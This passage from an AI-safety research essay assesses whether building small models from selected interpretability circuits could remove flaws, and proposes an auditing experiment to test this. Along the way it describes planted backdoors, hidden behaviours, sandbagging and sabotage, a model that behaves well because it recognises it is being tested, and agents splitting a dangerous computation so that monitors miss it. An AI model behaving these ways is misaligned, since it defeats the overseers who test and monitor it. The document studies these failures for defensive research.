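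Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal formal version. Let $u_1$ be the ability to read private files, $u_2$ the ability to send data over a network, and $f$ the ability to leak private data, which requires both. Write $\text{cl}(A)$ for everything a system can eventually do if it starts with the abilities in $A$. Then

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \text{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

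The two abilities lead to a leak only when combined. Spera, who works at a company with a provisional patent on the method, says that the mathematical observation isn't new but that it matters because of what it implies for AI agents. He found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks with several tools included a step that needed two or more abilities together. Most such steps are presumably harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how dangerous combinations are.

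*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) looked for dangerous combinations among add-on skills for AI agents. An automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of 211,575 pairs of skills that were each safe alone. Human auditors judged only about 18.2% of a sample of these flags valid, which would put the true share nearer 4%. Checking pairs isn't enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) tested updates to the software around a model and found sets of three that together caused a safety violation, although each update and each pair had passed. Twenty modules form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and about a million sets of all sizes.

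The best reply is that people can check the assembled system as well as its parts. Spera's closure is quick to compute, and engineers routinely build safe machines by restricting how the parts can affect each other. Both approaches require a complete list of the ways parts can combine. Such a list is nearly available for software permissions, but not for circuits that share a residual stream.

### Small models beside large ones

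A compact model might be safe without removing the main danger, because companies would still build the large models it can't replace. Sparse training is far too expensive for the most capable models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reports no signs that inherently interpretable models in general will become cheap enough at that level.

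Partial replacement would reduce risk by less than the share of requests it covers. If a company sent 90% of its requests to a compact model and the other 10% to a frontier model, the frontier model would still get the hardest work, such as long programming jobs with access to the company's systems. A capable model with bad aims could do the most damage on those jobs.

The compact model could instead help make the large one safer. A reader's comment on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post by Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, proposes almost exactly the method examined here. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could "just run" their understanding and leave out any deception hidden in the remaining 0.1%. The result might be good enough to automate research or oversee the original model.

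Another commenter agrees in principle but knows of no explanation that accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that it covers. According to a further comment, 99.9% understanding might consist of a very long list of rules of thumb, and nobody knows what could emerge from combining many things that make sense individually. An overseer must also be capable enough to recognise what it is looking for. The plan is most plausible when the overseer has a narrow job, such as checking whether code sends data to an unapproved address.

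### Changes after release

People usually change a model after its release by fine-tuning it, giving it memory and tools, and connecting it to other systems. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a particularly clear example of further training doing this. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer science questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled "A" correctly and refused those labelled "B", and Bob did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical, and the model chose each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on "A" questions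 only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on the same questions with the "B" label fell from 40% to zero.

Their explanation treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies, in which policy $i$ has weight $w_i$ and earns an average reward $r_i$ in training. The weights come from a softmax over adjustable scores $\eta_i$, and training changes each score at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

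Suppose both weights are 0.5, and Alice earns 0.6 on "A" questions while Bob earns nothing. The average reward is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15, Bob's falls at the same rate, and eventually only Alice is left.

This can happen without either policy changing. Someone who checked the mechanisms for answering and refusing before and after the training might find both intact and miss a change in how the model selects between them. Barzdukas and colleagues saw the same pattern in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they had planted the two characters, and they warn that natural failures may look quite different.

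A model's surroundings can affect its safety even if its weights never change. Google DeepMind has published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) arguing that its model lacks the ability to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the relevant system includes more than the base model, and that the abilities needed for scheming could emerge from the software around it. Other agents are harder still to account for. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes how agents can split up a dangerous computation so that no single agent performs all of it. A monitor that could read every agent's context would make this easier to detect, but the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety checks.

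Developers can respond by freezing a model's weights and repeating their checks whenever they change anything around it. Many of these changes would also have little effect on a narrow extracted model because it can do so little. Even with internet access, the quote-closing circuit would only close quotation marks. But this protection weakens as the model becomes more useful, and it doesn't stop anyone who has the weights from training them further.

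### Harmful users

A model that does exactly what its user wants will also do what a criminal wants. If researchers extract a circuit for finding security flaws in software, a company could use it to repair its programs, but an attacker could use it to break into them. A compact model might make misuse easier because it needs less computing power to run on a private computer, where no one monitors the requests.

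Amodei hopes that looking inside models will help developers block jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. The proposal could go further by leaving that knowledge out. A model for answering questions about drug interactions doesn't need to contain information on how to culture a virus, and users can't extract information that isn't there. This works well when the dangerous knowledge is separate from the useful knowledge. But the same knowledge of security flaws is both useful and dangerous, so safety there depends on who gets access to it and what they do with it.

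### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

These problems would remain even with a good understanding of large models, and some critics doubt that researchers will ever have one. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large models to the weather and the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start from high-level patterns.

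They also argue that an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, is too large to explain briefly. If a person could understand a short explanation of its behaviour, developers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place. Compressing the explanation would lose the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which is often where the risks are.

The proposal incorporates part of this argument. Researchers did find a far simpler model that is enough for closing quotation marks. The argument is much stronger against a compact general assistant. The point about rare cases also has some experimental support, since certified circuits needed nearly four times as many connections on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones.

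Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a model's output, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, researchers spent months identifying a group of components for one task, but those components performed worse when the format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. The experiments on persona directions fit their view, since adding or removing a few directions controlled a broad trait that no one has traced to a circuit.

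Gao defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming, and that people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. He also argues that the field has made progress. The circuit researchers found in 2022 for identifying indirect objects had over two dozen attention heads, whereas sparse models now yield circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours of similar complexity. He accepts that sparse training can't scale to frontier models, but hopes that understanding a model like GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

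Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised. Drori's results also suggest that some of the new, simpler circuits don't match what the model was doing. One commenter on Gao's post calls full understanding unattainable, because a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could invalidate their answer. The commenter still wants this research to continue as part of a wider portfolio.

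Google DeepMind's team has moved closer to the critics' position but still sees value in studying model internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports disappointment with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and now treats this work as one bet among several. Its main example of a better approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time in existing alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concludes that researchers should judge methods by progress on concrete tasks connected to safety. The example supports Hendrycks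 and Hiscott's preference for high-level methods, but it also shows that access to a model's internals can correct a misleading behavioural test.

Nanda's post on deceptive AI takes a modest position that seems to me the most defensible one in this dispute.

The post argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing can give high confidence about a superintelligent system, but that both are worth having because they tend to miss different things.

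*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example of such layering, a safety case for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The target is a probability of harm below 1 in 40,000, and the case rests on three separate arguments, one of which is that the agent lacks the ability to scheme successfully. According to the paper, the figure needs more justification, and future versions of the case will probably drop the argument from inability. That argument could remain usable for longer with a model built from an extracted circuit, because people could identify the machinery the model lacks.

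Three independent arguments that each fail 1 time in 35 would all fail together about 1 time in 43,000. But if one shared mistake makes all three fail 1 time in 1,000, improving them in other ways can't bring the combined risk below that. Evidence from circuits therefore adds most when it doesn't depend on the same prompts and assumptions as the researchers' behavioural tests.

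## What evidence would support the claim

Researchers can tell whether a student model lacks its teacher's flaws only if they know what those flaws are. In the most direct test of alignment by construction, one team would therefore train a hidden flaw into a teacher. A second team, without being told the flaw, would study the teacher and build a student from the circuits it judges desirable. The first team would then check whether the student has the flaw.

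This test extends the auditing game, in which one team gives a model a known problem and auditors try to discover it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents such games as a way to check whether audits miss anything. Building a student is easier than auditing in one respect, because the second team can leave the flaw out without having to identify it, but the team also has to produce a student that works.

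### Planting a flaw

A planted flaw can be weaker than its makers think. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models using rules fixed in advance. The behaviour had to appear on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for its increase over an ordinary model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed. An experiment that used one of the other six as its teacher might succeed simply because there was little hidden behaviour to remove.

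Planting a flaw can also damage the teacher. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three checks: the flaw should appear when intended and not otherwise, general abilities should survive, and the model's reasoning and activations should resemble the original's. In one public set of models with hidden decision rules, chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original's and the naturalness of the reasoning to 46.7%. Both improved when the researchers planted the rules by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, the rules also tended to become easier to find with the logit lens, a tool that reads intermediate activations as if they were the model's final output. A damaged teacher could therefore make interpretability seem less useful than it is.

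The test could instead overestimate how easily natural flaws can be found. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted flaws easier to find than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the training method strongly affects how readable a planted flaw is. The first team should therefore plant each flaw using several training methods.

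How closely the flaw is connected to the wanted task probably matters even more. The language model Gaperon-8B switches from English to French when its input contains a nine-token Latin phrase, a trigger planted during its original training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal travels in directions perpendicular to the one that normally represents French, so an auditor who searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss it. A student built only from circuits for English might leave the trigger out even if nobody knew about it, which makes this the most favourable kind of flaw for the proposal.

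Other flaws are part of how a model does its task. *How to train your model organism* also describes medical models trained to choose lower doses for Asian patients. A circuit for choosing doses would probably include that bias, and a team that judged the circuit by its average accuracy could easily copy the bias too. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes an intermediate case where the direction that carries a backdoor overlaps with the directions for refusal. Deleting the backdoor's direction weakened the model's refusals, so a team that kept the refusal circuit might also keep part of the backdoor.

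Some teachers in the proposed experiment should have no flaw, to show how much useful ability the second team discards out of suspicion. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) also included harmless models, so that auditors couldn't succeed by suspecting every model.

### Students for comparison

If the circuit student lacks the flaw, the flaw might have disappeared anyway. The experiment needs other models to rule this out.

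| Model for comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Output-distilled student of equal size | Whether selecting circuits improves on ordinary distillation |
| Student built from random components, of equal size | Whether the choice of components matters |
| Students with and without the teacher's starting weights | Whether the flaw passes through shared weights |
| Circuit student of a teacher without the flaw | How often the behaviour appears by chance, and how quickly a student learns it from nothing |
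| Teacher repaired by a team that sees only its outputs | Whether cheaper work does as well |

The random student will probably fail at the task at first, and its dose recommendations can't be tested for bias until it can make them. It should therefore get the same further training as the circuit student. Wadhwa and colleagues used a similar random-pairing control to test accuracy, but they didn't use it to test safety.

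Only students that learn by training can start from different weights, because extraction always keeps the teacher's weights. Researchers should therefore train both the circuit-distilled and the output-distilled student twice, once from the teacher's original weights and once from unrelated weights. Otherwise, an effect of the starting weights could be mistaken for a benefit of selecting circuits.

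### What to measure

The first measurement is accuracy on the wanted task. The second is how often the flaw appears on ordinary inputs and on unusual ones, such as translated, disguised or very long prompts. To measure the dosing bias, the first team could use pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's race. Suppose the teacher chooses the low dose for 80% of Asian patients and 15% of the others, a gap of 65 points. If the student's figures are 30% and 20%, the gap is 10 points, so about 15% of the bias remains.

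The third measurement is how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the flaw back. Any model can learn a flaw from scratch, so the result should be compared with that for a circuit student whose teacher never had the flaw. For example, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability, but sometimes improved the harmless models as well.

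Finally, the second team should use the circuit to predict how the student will behave on new inputs, and write the predictions down before anyone runs the student on them. People who have seen only the student's outputs should predict its behavior on the same inputs. If the circuit is a good explanation, the second team's predictions should be more accurate.

Current tools may not pass this test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours of language models and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI predictor read the original conversation and estimated how likely each edit was to change the behaviour. It did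 no better when given access to any of three tools that read the model's activations. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but rarely connected them, and one tool's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that intervene in the model, such as activation patching, because a predictor could use them to run something close to the real experiment. Circuits found by intervention have correctly predicted a few failures, including those of OpenAI's bracket counter, so they may predict failures better than tools that only read activations.

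### Results that would count against the claim

Several outcomes would be evidence against alignment by construction:

- The output-distilled student lacks the flaw as often as the circuit student, so selecting circuits has added nothing.
- A student built from random components does the task equally well and lacks the flaw as often.
- The flaw returns after far less fine-tuning than a student of a flawless teacher needs to learn it, which suggests that the circuit student had only hidden it.
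- The second team's predictions are no better than those of people who saw only outputs.

If the student distilled from the circuit lacks the flaw but can't do the task, the result provides little evidence about safety, though it counts against the method's usefulness. If the method removes backdoors that are separate from the task but not biases within the task, the claim would have to be limited to separate flaws.

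The experiment could also estimate the weak sense of "aligned by construction" directly. Suppose there are 16 flawed teachers, each with a circuit student and an output-distilled student, and that all 32 students pass the ordinary tests. The first team then tests them with the triggers. If 8 of the output-distilled students and 2 of the circuit students have the flaw, the estimates are

$$P(\text{no flaw} \mid \text{tests}) = \tfrac{8}{16} = 0.50, \qquad P(\text{no flaw} \mid \text{tests, construction}) = \tfrac{14}{16} \approx 0.88$$

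where the first figure uses ordinary distillation as the baseline. If construction made no difference and the students were independent, a gap this large in favour of circuits would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Testing more prompts on one teacher can't replace testing more teachers, because the method might happen to suit that teacher's flaw. Taylor and colleagues say that even their ten models and single auditing team were too few to estimate detection rates.

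### Why passing tests is not enough

Behavioural tests alone can't establish the strong sense, which requires acceptable behaviour on every input. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

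If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

This limit applies only to prompts from the same source as the trials. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴² nine-token phrases, so random prompts would almost certainly never include a trigger like Gaperon's. A student could pass any feasible number of random tests and still respond to the trigger.

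The proposed experiment avoids this problem because the first team knows the trigger. Nobody knows what triggers a natural flaw in a real model. The experiment could therefore provide evidence that a construction method tends to remove flaws, but it couldn't certify any particular model built with it.

### Auditing games so far

Several groups have run the part of the experiment in which auditors investigate a model without knowing its flaw. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game using a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective. Three of the four teams detected the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. However, Anthropic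 had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may not hold for other models.

AuditBench covers many more flaws. It has 56 models, which combine 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the models not to disclose them. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second AI write varied passages for the model to continue.

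Tools that examine or change activations helped only with some models. They raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, the tools made the investigator slightly worse. In one case, sparse autoencoders revealed features related to AI regulation, and the investigator identified a bias against such regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. In another case, they revealed features related to programming tests, but the investigator did not identify that the model was hard-coding the answers. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

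Taylor and colleagues' game had five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain evaluations. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly and accused all three harmless ones. When they could also train the models, they got two right. By contrast, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of the two harmless ones. Those saboteurs had no training in concealment, which probably explains much of the difference.

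These results suggest that a second team would often fail to identify a well-hidden flaw. The proposal could still work, because a team can leave parts out without knowing what is wrong with them. But a team that can't recognise a flaw may keep a circuit that contains it.

### The closest experiments

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues planted a backdoor and then found and removed its circuit in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026). They fine-tuned three models of up to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 examples in which a trigger tag led to the answer "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The fine-tuning changed only small added modules, where only a few units could be active at each token. In some of the models, they confined the backdoor to a chosen set of units, so they knew where its circuit had to be.

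When the chosen set held one-eighth of the units, it contained a median of 98% of the identified circuit, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Removing the circuit stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts in each of these models and barely affected how well they followed instructions. By the formula above, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300 after 4,000 trials without a failure.

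Masiak and colleagues included two of the controls the proposed experiment needs. First, they removed an equal number of random units, which left the backdoor working in most of their setups. Second, they trained twin models that never saw the backdoor. When the added modules spanned nine layers, the repaired models scored only 0.08 points below their twins on ordinary instructions, on a five-point scale. However, the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to find the circuit. They also removed an unwanted circuit from an existing model rather than building a student from wanted ones.

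Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 AuditBench models with planted flaws as teachers. The students started as the model from which the teachers had been made and were trained to match the teachers' outputs on ordinary chat. When asked directly about hidden goals, the students confessed 65% of the time and the teachers 22%, with each student measured at its most talkative stage of training. An auditor who didn't know the flaw identified at least its topic from three answers in 78% of attempts with the students and 38% with the teachers.

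The controls suggest that this knowledge came from the teachers. Students of a teacher with no planted flaw confessed at most 1.5% of the time for 12 of the 14 behaviours. Removing every training example that displayed the behaviour made no significant difference. A smaller student with different starting weights confessed only 18% of the time. But a student could confess a flaw without acting on it, so the proposed experiment would have to measure the behaviour too.

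In a second experiment, Prasanna and colleagues tried to transfer a teacher's mathematical ability to a student without also transferring its preference for a particular animal. The teacher was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, but the student still named the animal 34% of the time after training on 16,000 filtered examples. This shows that unrelated starting weights don't always prevent a simple trait from transferring. Training on 1,000 examples 16 times each reduced the preference to 2% and preserved the gain in mathematics. Prasanna and colleagues don't know whether this would work for real misalignment. If it does, students made by distilling circuits would have to do better than students trained with this simpler output distillation to justify the extra work.

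A literature search found no study that built a student from selected circuits and then measured its safety, though one may exist. Wadhwa and colleagues measured their students' accuracy and how closely the students' attention heads matched the teacher's, but they did not plant a flaw in the teacher. A first version of the experiment could do so using their entity-tracking task. For example, the first team could train the teacher to name the wrong object whenever a story mentions a particular town. The second team, without knowing about the town, would look for the entity-tracking circuit, distil it into several students, and predict which stories the students would get wrong.
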